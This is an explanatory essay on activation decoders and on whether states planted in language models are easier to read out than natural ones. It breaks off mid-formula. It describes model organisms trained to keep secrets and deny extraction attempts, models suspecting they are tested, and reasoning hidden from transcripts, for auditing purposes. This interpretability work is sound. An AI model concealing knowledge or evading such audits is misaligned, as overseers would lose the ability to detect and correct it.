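# Why Planted Internal States May Be Easier to Verbalize Than Natural Ones

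## What are planted and natural internal states, and why does the difference matter?

An activation decoder is a language model that takes another language model's internal state as input and describes in ordinary words what that state contains. Researchers use decoders to find things that a model has worked out but does not mention in its output, such as a guess about the user or a suspicion that the conversation is a test. To measure a decoder's accuracy before relying on it, they need cases where they already know the answer. They usually create these cases with planted states, which they put into the model on purpose, for instance by training it to keep a secret word. Natural states arise from the model's ordinary training and the text it is processing. Researchers mostly test decoders on planted states but use them on natural ones, and it is an open question how far accuracy on planted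 states carries over.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model used in many decoder experiments, has 36 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers.

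Such a list is a vector, which has a direction and a length. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an activation is a sum of many vectors. Some of these come from single neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. The sum combines information about the current word, the topic, the grammar, expectations about the next word and whatever else the model has picked up. A state's strength is the size of its contribution relative to the rest of the sum.

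### How researchers read activations

The simplest readouts return words from a fixed list. The logit lens (2020) takes an activation from the middle of the model, applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into a prediction of the next word, and shows the highest-scoring vocabulary words. Researchers are still developing the idea. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens, which also reads out concepts through a single linear map at each layer, more reliably than its predecessor from the same year. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is true, so every new property requires labelled examples and more training. Patchscopes (2024) came closer to free description by inserting an activation into a prompt for the same model, with no extra training, and letting the model write.

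Decoders go further by training a model for the job. An activation oracle is a decoder that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning (training further) a copy of the model under study, the target model. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and at each placeholder the researchers add one of the target model's activations to the oracle's own residual stream, using this rule:

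h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and the double bars stand for length. The rule rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its original length.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about a system prompt, the standing instructions given to the target model (to talk like a pirate, for example). Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to twenty tokens that came just before or just after the activations. The right answers came from the text or from instructions the researchers had written, never from independent knowledge of what the activation held. An oracle can therefore do well by text inversion, which means recovering the nearby text from the activation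 and guessing the answer from that text. The usual check is a transcript-only baseline, the score of a reader who sees the text but no activations. If the baseline does as well as the oracle, reading the activations added nothing on that task.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no questions and no answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. An NLA is a pair of models. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and has to produce the activation again. Both begin as copies of the target model, and because a raw copy writes nonsense when it meets an activation, the team gave them a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised snippets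 of text, and the two models learned to get from the activation at the end of a snippet to the summary and back. After that, reinforcement learning rewarded the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor came close to the original activation, while the reconstructor kept learning from the verbalizer's latest texts. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

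where h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average activation, and E an average over many samples. A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation, in proportion to how much of the activation it accounts for, and has no term for truth or for usefulness to a human reader. If a state accounts for one per cent of the variance and is independent of the rest, describing it perfectly can raise the score by about 0.01 at most. A verbalizer with a limit of fewer than 500 tokens may gain more by naming the genre of the text or quoting a phrase from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the verbalizers made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which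 stayed roughly flat through training.

### Why natural states have no answer key

A claim about an activation can't be checked the way a claim about a text can, because nobody knows independently what the activation encodes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, says this is why the method includes a reconstructor. The researchers could not check an explanation directly, so they checked whether the activation could be reconstructed from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same problem when they asked whether Claude privately suspected that it was being tested. Nobody can observe that belief, so they changed the inputs in ways that should raise or lower the suspicion and confirmed that the NLA's reports moved in the expected direction.

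Planting a state gets round the problem, and there are two ways to do it. Injection works during a run. Researchers find a direction that stands for a concept by comparing activations on passages that differ in that concept, and they add this injected vector while the model processes unrelated text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did so for 58 concepts in Qwen3-8B with the rule

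h ← h + αmv

in which v is the concept's direction scaled to length one, m is the median length of an activation at that layer, and α is a dial that the experimenter sets. At α = 1, the setting behind most of their scores, the added vector is as long as a typical whole activation. They injected at layer 12, let the model carry on computing, gave a later activation to the NLA, and had another model judge whether the resulting text was noticeably about the concept.

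Researchers can fine-tune a model on examples that instil a secret, a false belief or an unwanted behaviour. This produces a model organism, a model with a known peculiarity that serves as a test case. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the planted knowledge is stored there and remains across conversations. Researchers can also subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same text. This activation difference removes much of what the text contributes and leaves what the training changed. Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to their oracles as well.

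Two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests show how different planted and natural states can be. One uses twenty Taboo models, which are model organisms that each give hints about their own secret word without ever saying it. For the model whose word is "ship", the NLA reads the activation at the token that opens the model's reply, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the NLA's text and guesses three words, and the trial succeeds if "ship" is among them. The correct answer is known because the researchers chose the word, and decoders recover such words more often than earlier tools that read activations.

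The other test uses 849 English essays by writers with nine different first languages, including Korean. The researchers removed any essay that stated or directly implied the writer's first language. An unmodified Qwen3-8B processes each essay. Inferring the writer's first language could help it predict the next word, because writers with different first languages have different habits in English. If it makes this inference about a Korean speaker's essay, its activations should contain the conclusion "the author's first language is Korean", although no one planted it there. The answer key gives the writer's first language but doesn't show whether Qwen3-8B inferred it, so when the NLA's text doesn't mention Korean, the NLA may have missed the conclusion or there may have been nothing to find. Bazzani and Mossing have indirect evidence that the activations do contain something to find. They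 asked Qwen3-8B for the first language, and for two similar attributes of other texts, using 32 different wordings. Under almost every wording, it was more accurate when given the NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when given the text.

### Present in the activation, or put into words

A test score does not separate whether an activation contains a piece of information from whether the decoder mentions it. Bazzani and Mossing see three possible causes when a decoder fails to mention something. The activation may lack the information, as they suspect is the case for a blog author's age in Qwen3-8B. The activation may contain the information, but the training reward does not encourage the decoder to report it. Or the reward may encourage reporting it, but the decoder has not yet learned how.

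The opposite error also occurs. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic gave the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle with practice at guessing demographics might put the pieces together itself and answer "Irish", leading a researcher to credit the target model with a belief it never formed. A probe is less prone to this error because it is too simple to do much reasoning of its own, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

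Planting helps separate the two claims, though less than one might expect. When researchers inject a vector, they know it was in the activation at that layer and position, so a miss is mostly due to the decoder or to what the intervening layers did to the vector. When they fine-tune a secret into a model, they know the model has it somewhere, but not whether it shows up in the particular activation they give the decoder. For a natural state, they have neither guarantee.

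### The claim under test

The suspicion that planted states are easy tests rests on three properties they may have and one inference people draw from the test scores.

Planted and natural states may differ in strength. An experimenter who injects a vector chooses its size. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret doesn't set the secret's size directly, but training that drills a single behaviour might make it large. Only the state's size relative to the rest of the activation can matter here, because oracles and NLAs both rescale an activation to a standard length before reading it.

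A planted state is also more constant across texts than a natural one, though it need not be equally visible at every token. A Taboo model's secret is "ship" whether the user asks for a recipe or demands to know the word, so a researcher can try many prompts and look for the same thing each time, even though the word is easier to detect at some tokens than others. A model's conclusion about an author's first language applies to one essay, probably takes shape over several sentences, and is replaced when the model reads the next essay.

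The last of the three is how close the state is to a single word. "Ship" is a word the model reads and writes all the time, and a judge can mark the answer by matching a string. The Korean example also has a convenient word, but that word alone is not enough to identify the state, since an essay about Seoul would also produce "Korean". Other states have no word of their own. For example, Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA's text shows that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have answered without the hint.

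Planted states don't have these properties by definition. A researcher who injects a vector at a tiny α gets a weak planted state, and a model halfway through a French novel presumably represents "French" strongly at nearly every position without any intervention. So it is an empirical question whether the planted states that researchers actually use have each property.

The ambitious form of the inference from planted to natural states is that a decoder which recovers 60 per cent of planted secrets will recover about 60 per cent of the natural states an investigator cares about. The modest form is only that the decoder with the better score on planted states will also be better on natural ones. The modest form could hold even if planted states have all three properties, as long as every decoder loses accuracy at about the same rate as states get fainter. Either form could also fail for reasons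 unrelated to those properties. Karvonen and colleagues mixed 90 per cent ordinary chat data into the training of their Taboo models so that the secret would not leave a trace that was artificially easy to read. They still called their benchmarks simplified and narrow, because real training changes a model in many more ways than fine-tuning it on a single behaviour does.

### What depends on the answer

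Anthropic already uses NLAs to examine models before release, including in the alignment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Bazzani and Mossing add another example, an investigation during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. The states of interest in this work are natural ones. Such tools are also becoming more necessary because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated reader of transcripts to catch. Lindsey concludes that it is now more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Anthropic warns that NLA explanations can be wrong, and its researchers try to corroborate findings by independent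 methods before fully trusting them.

If a decoder produces an alarming description, an investigator can follow it up by other means. It is harder to interpret an NLA's description of a model's activations that contains no sign of deception. How much that should reassure the investigator depends on how likely the NLA would have been to mention deception if it were there, and almost all estimates of that likelihood come from states that researchers planted.

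## Are injected vectors stronger than the states a model forms itself?

Researchers choose the strength of an injected vector, so they can calculate how much of the activation it makes up. It is harder to measure how much a concept contributes when the model forms it from text it reads, and there is much less evidence on that.

### Building a concept vector and adding it

To build a vector for a concept such as bread, researchers run the model on a set of passages about bread and a matching set about other things, and record the activations at one layer. They average each set and subtract:

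d = (mean activation on text about the concept) − (mean activation on other text)

Averaging cancels out what varies from passage to passage, and subtracting removes what the two sets share, such as ordinary English grammar. The result mostly represents the concept, plus anything else that happened to differ between the sets. Bazzani and Mossing used 64 pairs of passages for each concept, all written by Claude Opus 4.8. They left out the first token of each passage because it is an attention sink, a position the model attends to heavily regardless of the text's topic.

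Dividing d by its own length gives v, which then enters the residual stream by Bazzani and Mossing's rule:

h′ = h + αmv

Here h is the original activation, m the typical activation length at that layer and α the strength. The division removes the length of d, which roughly measures how far the model's own activations move when a text turns to the subject of bread. The size of the planted state therefore depends only on α and m.

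### How much of the activation the vector fills

Squared lengths are the convenient measure here, because the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up and because the NLA's reward is also a squared distance. Expanding the formula gives

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² + 2αm(h·v) + α²m²

If v is at right angles to h, the middle term is zero. If h also has the typical length m, the total is m²(1 + α²), and the injected part holds a share of

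α² / (1 + α²)

The table shows this calculation for several strengths. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Strength α | Injected share of squared length | Cosine between h′ and v | Length of h′ (typical = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.89 | 2.24 |
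| 4 | 94% | 0.97 | 4.12 |

At Bazzani and Mossing's usual setting of α = 1, the injected vector accounts for half of the activation's squared length. At α = 2 it accounts for four fifths, which leaves one fifth for everything the model worked out about the text. A natural feature, meaning a component that stands for one property of the text, would account for about 1 per cent if it were a tenth as long as the whole activation. The vector injected at α = 1 would then have fifty times the feature's share. One tenth is a round number chosen for illustration, and a real feature could be larger or smaller.

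The injection also shrinks everything else that a decoder receives. After the usual rescaling, an oracle or NLA receives the original content at 71 per cent of its normal size when α = 1 and 45 per cent when α = 2.

These figures rest on assumptions that can make them too high or too low. They treat h and v as being at right angles, which is a fair guess for unrelated text, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.016. If the passage already concerns bread, h and v overlap and the injected share grows. The injected vector also has the same length at every token, while the length of h varies. At α = 1, the injected share is 80 per cent on a token whose activation is half the typical length and 20 per cent on one whose activation is twice the typical length.

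The calculation also measures length from zero, whereas the variance that NLAs are meant to explain is measured from the average activation. Activations at a given layer tend to have a large part in common, and subtracting it makes the injected vector a larger share of what remains. If the common part made up half of the original activation's squared length, the injected share at α = 1 would rise from 50 to 67 per cent, and the small natural feature's share from 1 to about 2 per cent.

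Finally, the figures apply only at the layer where the vector is injected. Every later layer adds to the stream, and may carry the concept to other positions, transform it or partly cancel it. Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA reads layer 24, twelve layers after the injection.

Even with those qualifications, the gap is wide compared with the precision of the decoders. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside replication on a Qwen model, left 30 per cent unexplained with a fifth as many training documents. A description could omit twenty independent features of 1 per cent each and still score 0.8 on an activation, but omitting a single vector that made up half of the activation would lose around half of the score. A verbalizer rewarded for this score should therefore have learned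 to mention large components first, although its training activations came from ordinary text and contained no injected vectors.

A 1 per cent component may still be readable. Its cosine with the activation is 0.1, about six times the 0.016 typical of random directions, so a probe built for that one direction might detect it easily. Real activations vary more along meaningful directions than random vectors would, so the probe's task is harder than this comparison suggests. But a decoder's main difficulty is that it isn't given a direction to look for and has only a paragraph to describe the activation.

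### Lindsey's experiments on Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to report concepts injected into their own activations, without a separate decoder. The injected vector for each of 50 words was the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that word, minus the mean activation for 100 other words. The test prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model wrote its answer.

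Lindsey tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout each model, with 50 trials for each combination. A trial succeeded only if the answer was coherent and the model said it had detected something before mentioning the concept, then identified it. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection.

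The model succeeded most often in reporting the injected concept at strengths 2 and 4. When it failed at low strengths, it usually answered that there was no injected thought. At high strengths, the concept took over the answer. With "dust" injected, the model wrote about a speck of dust as though one were in front of it, and with "vegetables" it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Stronger injections often produced garbled text. The model failed to report some concepts even at strengths that were enough for others, so weak injection can't be the only reason it missed them.

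In a related experiment, Lindsey injected a word's vector over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked Opus 4.1 either to say which word came to mind or to copy the sentence. Here too, the model succeeded at intermediate strengths, where it could both name the word and copy the sentence, though only at certain layers.

Lindsey's strengths are on a different scale from α in the formula above. Lindsey appears to multiply the unnormalised difference d, whereas Bazzani and Mossing multiply a unit vector by the length of a typical activation. If the length of d is a fraction r of a typical activation's length, then Lindsey's strength s corresponds to α = s·r. If r were 0.25, strength 1 would be α = 0.25, with an injected share of 6 per cent, and strength 4 would be α = 1, with a share of 50 per cent. Lindsey's strength 2 could therefore be much weaker than α = 2.

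The raw scale has the advantage that its unit comes from the model's own activations. At strength 1, the injected vector is the difference between the model's activation when it is about to discuss a concept, such as dust, and its average activation when it is about to discuss something else. The concept is the only topic of that conversation, which already favours a strong representation of it. The strengths that worked best were 2 and 4, so the planted states that the model could report in this experiment were typically larger than the states from which Lindsey had copied them.

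However, Lindsey asked the model to notice something out of place, and a concept at its natural size might be easy to describe without seeming out of place. The need for strength 2 or more is therefore evidence about detecting an injection, and only indirect evidence about how strong a state must be for an outside decoder to describe it.

### Turning the strength up and down in open models

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the test on Google's open model Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts and the same four strengths. The best overall setting was strength 4 at layer 37 of 62. Gemma reported an injection on 10.8 per cent of trials at strength 2 and about 39 per cent at strength 4, with no false alarms at either strength.

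They also found a mechanism that helps explain why injection strength matters. Some of the model's internal features, which they call evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. These suppress a smaller group of "gate" features that push the model towards answering "No" by default. When the team switched off all the carriers feeding the most important gate, its activity roughly doubled, even with a concept injected at strength 4. On this account, a weak injection registers inside the model but doesn't suppress the gates enough to change the answer.

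Other results from the same study are evidence against strength as the main explanation. When the researchers removed the direction that drives Gemma's refusals, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a constant vector that made the model more likely to report injections, and detection of concepts not used in training rose by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. The injections were no larger in either case. Detection at the same strength setting also ranged from 97 per cent for "trees" to zero for "monuments", and differences in vector length did not explain this.

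The multiple that works also depends on the model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two much larger open models, again multiplying the raw difference vector. They used strengths from 3.5 to 6 on Qwen3-235B. On Llama 3.1 405B they tried 3 to 11 and kept 7 to 10, where the effect was clear enough to study. Averaged over strengths, the detection rate at the best layer was 53.9 per cent for Qwen and 31.7 per cent for Llama. Even when the models detected an injection, they often did not name the right concept.

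Those rates leave out incoherent answers, and coherence fell as injection strength rose. Lederman and Mahowald required only 5 per cent of answers to be coherent, so detection at high strengths can look better than it would if every trial counted. Strong injection also disturbed Qwen's answers to other questions. On 29 per cent of trials at layer 30 and strength 6, the model claimed to feel as though it had hands. Detection was higher than that at the same setting, so this disturbance doesn't explain the whole effect, but injection at these strengths changes much more than one concept.

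In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a case where injection made a model more likely to answer "Yes" whatever the question, which fully explained its apparent ability to detect injected thoughts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, whether it had detected an injected thought in a given sentence. With an injection at the first layer and a strength of 5, accuracy reached 97.3 per cent after adjusting for the model's usual preference for "No". Under the same injections, they then asked factual questions to which the answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The preference for "Yes" rose by almost the same amount on both kinds of question, 3.22 against 3.19 in the model's raw output scores.

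So they designed tasks that a model could not solve just by leaning towards "Yes". In one, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, such as 3 and 7, and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The model chose correctly 83 per cent of the time for that pair with injections at layer 3, and 73 per cent of the time for strengths 2 and 6. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In the other task, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The best accuracy was 88 per cent, at layer 2 with strength 5, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

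Both abilities vanished when the injection came later in the network. From layer 15 on, accuracy on strength comparison averaged 47 per cent. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the model needing several layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and to the residual stream tending to recover. After an early injection, the difference from the undisturbed run shrank along the injected direction from layer to layer. This affects the arithmetic above, since a vector that makes up half of the activation at layer 12 may make up much less by layer 24. Consistent with this, the descriptions from Bazzani and Mossing's NLA mentioned a concept injected at layer 12 more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24.

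Early layers may owe some of their advantage to the injected vector's size relative to the activation. Hahami and colleagues use unit vectors, as in the formula above, but set the strength α in absolute units, with no factor m. Activations generally get longer from layer to layer, so a strength of 5 is a larger share of the activation at layer 2 than at layer 20. An experiment that kept α fixed relative to the activation's length at each layer would separate this effect from any other advantage of early layers.

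### Large, or merely out of place?

Injection changes an activation's direction as well as its length. At α = 1 the activation is about 41 per cent longer than normal, and its direction might combine a paragraph of tax law with a strong representation of bread, a mixture that few ordinary texts would produce. This could make the injected concept easier to read, because it stands out from an unrelated passage. It could also make the concept harder to read for a decoder trained only on activations from ordinary text. The garbled answers at high strengths show that the model carrying the vector stops working properly when the injection is strong enough, and a decoder built from a copy of that model may have similar trouble.

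Random vectors are a useful comparison because they are equally large and even less like anything the model normally computes. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. So size and strangeness alone have fairly little effect, and the direction has to be one the model already uses. But reversed concept vectors were detected about as well as the originals at strength 4, and the words the model then reported followed no pattern. A disturbance along an axis the model already uses seems to be enough for it to report that something is there, even when the vector has no obvious meaning.

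Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated size from the other factors more cleanly. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about it in the second turn. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model could answer correctly only by using its stored internal states from the first turn. They applied the vector across the middle third of the layers at a fixed strength of 20, but this study uses its own scale, so that number can't be compared with strengths in the other studies. For two larger models, they used strengths of 2.5 and 10.

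The injection had the same strength throughout, but its effect depended on the prompt. With a bare question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent with the injection and 0.2 per cent without. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9 per cent with the injection and 0.8 per cent without. A vaguer question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient, raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates with and without an injection) to as much as 84 per cent. The best result came when the prompt included a page of meaningless filler Latin.

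The signal also did not depend on the final answer. In the intermediate layers, the logit lens showed a probability of "yes" close to 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, followed by a sharp drop in the last two or three layers. The state could be read inside the model, yet the model still usually denied it. Replacing each concept vector with random noise of the same length changed the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 points for the real concepts.

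This is mixed evidence for the argument about strength. It shows that a model can fail to mention a strong planted state, so a large α doesn't guarantee a high score. It also means that the low rates in some of these experiments partly reflect a model's reluctance to talk about its own internals. A separate decoder has no such reluctance and might read the same vectors easily.

Researchers also select for planted states that work. They sweep over layers and strengths and report the settings that succeed. Bazzani and Mossing chose layer 12 because injection there steered the model most coherently and effectively, and they dropped one concept, xylophones, because its vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. This is sensible for a test with a known answer, which needs vectors that produce the intended concepts. But natural states go through no comparable filter. A model's half-formed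 suspicion about a user stays in the activations whether or not it is strong enough to steer anything.

### How large are natural concepts?

Few direct measurements of natural concept components exist, and none of the teams above set out to measure how large a concept is in ordinary text. The closest is an experiment without injection, in which Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as aquariums. Lindsey then measured the cosine between the activations on the sentence's tokens and the concept vector for that word. The square of a cosine is a share of squared length, so these results can be added directly to the table above. A cosine of 0.1 is a share of 1 per cent, and a cosine of 0.3 is 9 per cent.

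All the models represented the word more strongly than the baseline Lindsey obtained from unrelated words. The representation spiked on particular tokens, with no obvious pattern, and was weaker when the model was told not to think about the word. In Opus 4.1 it had faded to the baseline by the final layer. Bazzani and Mossing, by contrast, inject a vector of the same size at every token, so a reader given a random token will always find the injected concept but may well miss a natural spike. However, a concept the model holds in mind on request is an unusual natural state, and probably a stronger one than an inference the model makes in passing.

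A better comparison would use the concept vector as a ruler. Researchers could run the model on ordinary documents, subtract the average activation, and measure how far each activation extends along v:

α_nat = (h − h̄)·v / m

where h̄ is the average activation. This gives each token a natural strength on the same scale as the injected one. They could then inject concepts at the strengths that ordinary text produces, and see how much of the decoder's score survives.

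Even this measure would tend to overestimate how strongly the model represents a concept. An activation on a passage about flour or breakfast would extend some way along the bread direction without the model having bread in mind. The method also works only for concepts with a supply of passages to average. It is easy to write 64 passages about bread, but much harder to collect 64 in which the model privately suspects that it is being tested and 64 matching ones in which it doesn't, because sorting them would require the readings that the decoder is supposed to provide.

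## Why do secrets trained into a model leave readable traces?

A researcher who fine-tunes a model to keep a secret chooses the training examples, but the training process determines how large the resulting state is and where it appears. Decoders can still recover many of these secrets from activations on text that never mentions them. One reason is that training on one narrow subject can shift a model's activations on all text, including unrelated text.

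### Reading secrets out of fine-tuned models

Many of the test cases come from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which trained three families of secret-keeping models. The Taboo models learned from 300 conversations in which the assistant gave hints and the user guessed. The secret word never appears in those conversations, so the model has to infer it. The User Gender models learned from 500 questions on topics such as health, with answers that always suited a woman or always suited a man. The Secret Side Constraint models receive an extra instruction in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. They learned from 43,000 examples to obey the instruction without revealing it. All three training sets also included attempts to extract the secret, to teach the models not to disclose it.

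Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on these families. For Taboo, they told the model to reveal the word, collected its activations on that prompt, and asked the oracle what the secret word was. They had trained the oracle only on activations from the original model, never from a fine-tuned one. It named the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59 per cent compared with 52. On the user's gender, it scored 97 per cent, where guessing would score 50. On two of the three tasks, the oracle matched or beat the best methods that rely on prompting alone.

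The score of 21 per cent on single secret words is low partly because Cywiński and colleagues had already made the task harder. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), by four members of the same team, describes the first Taboo models, which were trained only on hints and on denials of the user's guesses. In an early draft of the later paper, the team again added no unrelated data and found that the models' activations had become biased towards the secret, which made methods that read the internals "unrealistically effective" on Taboo. They then retrained the Taboo and User Gender models with ten times as many ordinary chat examples as secret-related ones. After that, nearly every method failed on Taboo when the user demanded the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse such a demand without representing the word internally,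 so the word is present in the activations for only a fraction of its responses.

The oracle's accuracy also depends on which tokens' activations it receives. Karvonen and colleagues usually gave it the activations for the whole prompt, but on Taboo it did noticeably better with only those for the token that opens the model's reply. For an oracle trained only on questions about system prompts, this change raised accuracy from 4.4 to 21.6 per cent. The secret in these retrained models is therefore spread unevenly across the text.

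Oracles had more trouble with models that had learned many facts instead of one. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of and interviews with 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, sport, board game and so on. They then gave the model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person. For the open models, oracles answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy of the model. For Claude Haiku 3.5 they answered 35 per cent correctly. The comparison with Taboo is loose, because the questions differ and the knowledge was fragile. The fine-tuned models answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, which is close to guessing. Still, a Taboo model needs its one secret in every game, whereas a fact about an invented person is useful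 only when that person's name comes up.

### One shift on every text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave traces of that subject in its activations on unrelated text. They measured the activation difference δ between a model organism and its original model, at the middle layer, on 10,000 samples of general web text. They then averaged δ over the samples at each of the first five token positions. If training had changed the model only on the fine-tuning subject, these averages should have held little information about it, because the web text was unrelated.

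They read the averages in two main ways. Using a version of Patchscopes, they inserted the average into a prompt that repeats tokens in a simple pattern and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also used steering, adding a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They used an automatic search to find the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent.

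One model organism learned to love cats by training on sequences of numbers. Patchscopes returned "cat" and "kitty", and steering made it put a cat into the barista joke. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". A model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with something like a cake-baking manual. At the best position, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, averaged by type of organism and model.

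Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Twenty organisms had learned false facts from invented documents, six had trained on bad advice, six were Taboo models and one was the cat lover. To avoid relying on their own judgement, the researchers gave the readouts to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the fine-tuning was for. Other agents could only chat with the original and fine-tuned models. A grading model scored each description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a 2 meant the agent had found the general topic, and higher scores required specific facts.

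| Agent | Prompts it could send | Organisms with a grade of 2 or more | Organisms with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readouts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the readouts and five prompts, the agent identified the broad purpose more than twice as often as a chat-only agent with fifty prompts, and found the details about thirty times as often. Taboo was an exception, because Taboo models openly say they are playing a guessing game, so chat-only agents did very well there.

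Averaging over 10,000 texts gives this method an advantage that has little to do with strength. Suppose the difference on each text is

δ = b + e

where b is the same on every text and e varies independently from text to text, with a typical length s. In the average over n texts, b keeps its full size while the varying part shrinks to about s/√n. With n = 10,000, that is s/100. A constant shift only a twentieth as long as the varying part would then be five times as long as what remains of it. The averaged readouts are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning produces a constant state, and weaker evidence that the state is large in any one activation. By the same arithmetic, averaging would nearly erase a conclusion that the model draws about one text and drops at the next.

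Other results suggest that the constant part is also fairly large. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the activation differences for the first ten tokens of a single prompt, the barista joke, without averaging over thousands of texts. The organisms were six models trained on bad financial, medical or sporting advice. An agent that read the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, which meant it had identified the subject of the training. Minder and colleagues' method scored about the same. Neither method could have scored higher on most of these models, because only one of the six gave bad answers at any notable rate outside its subject.

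In another experiment, Minder and colleagues compared each organism with the raw pretrained model from before its chat training, so the difference included the effects of both chat training and the false facts. The traces were fainter, but the agent's grades were not significantly different for ten organisms, five false facts in each of two models. Ordinary chat training alone left little or no detectable trace. Training on a broader field, a case between chat training and a single quirk, left weaker but partly readable traces.

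### Why training installs a constant

Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to the uniformity of the training data. If every example concerns the same false facts about cakes, a model can predict them better by always representing cakes, whatever the text. Training never penalises this, because no example is about anything else. On this account, the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns a feature of the training set that doesn't hold elsewhere.

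They tested the account by removing the shift. Let δ̄ be the average difference at one position. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

h̃ = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

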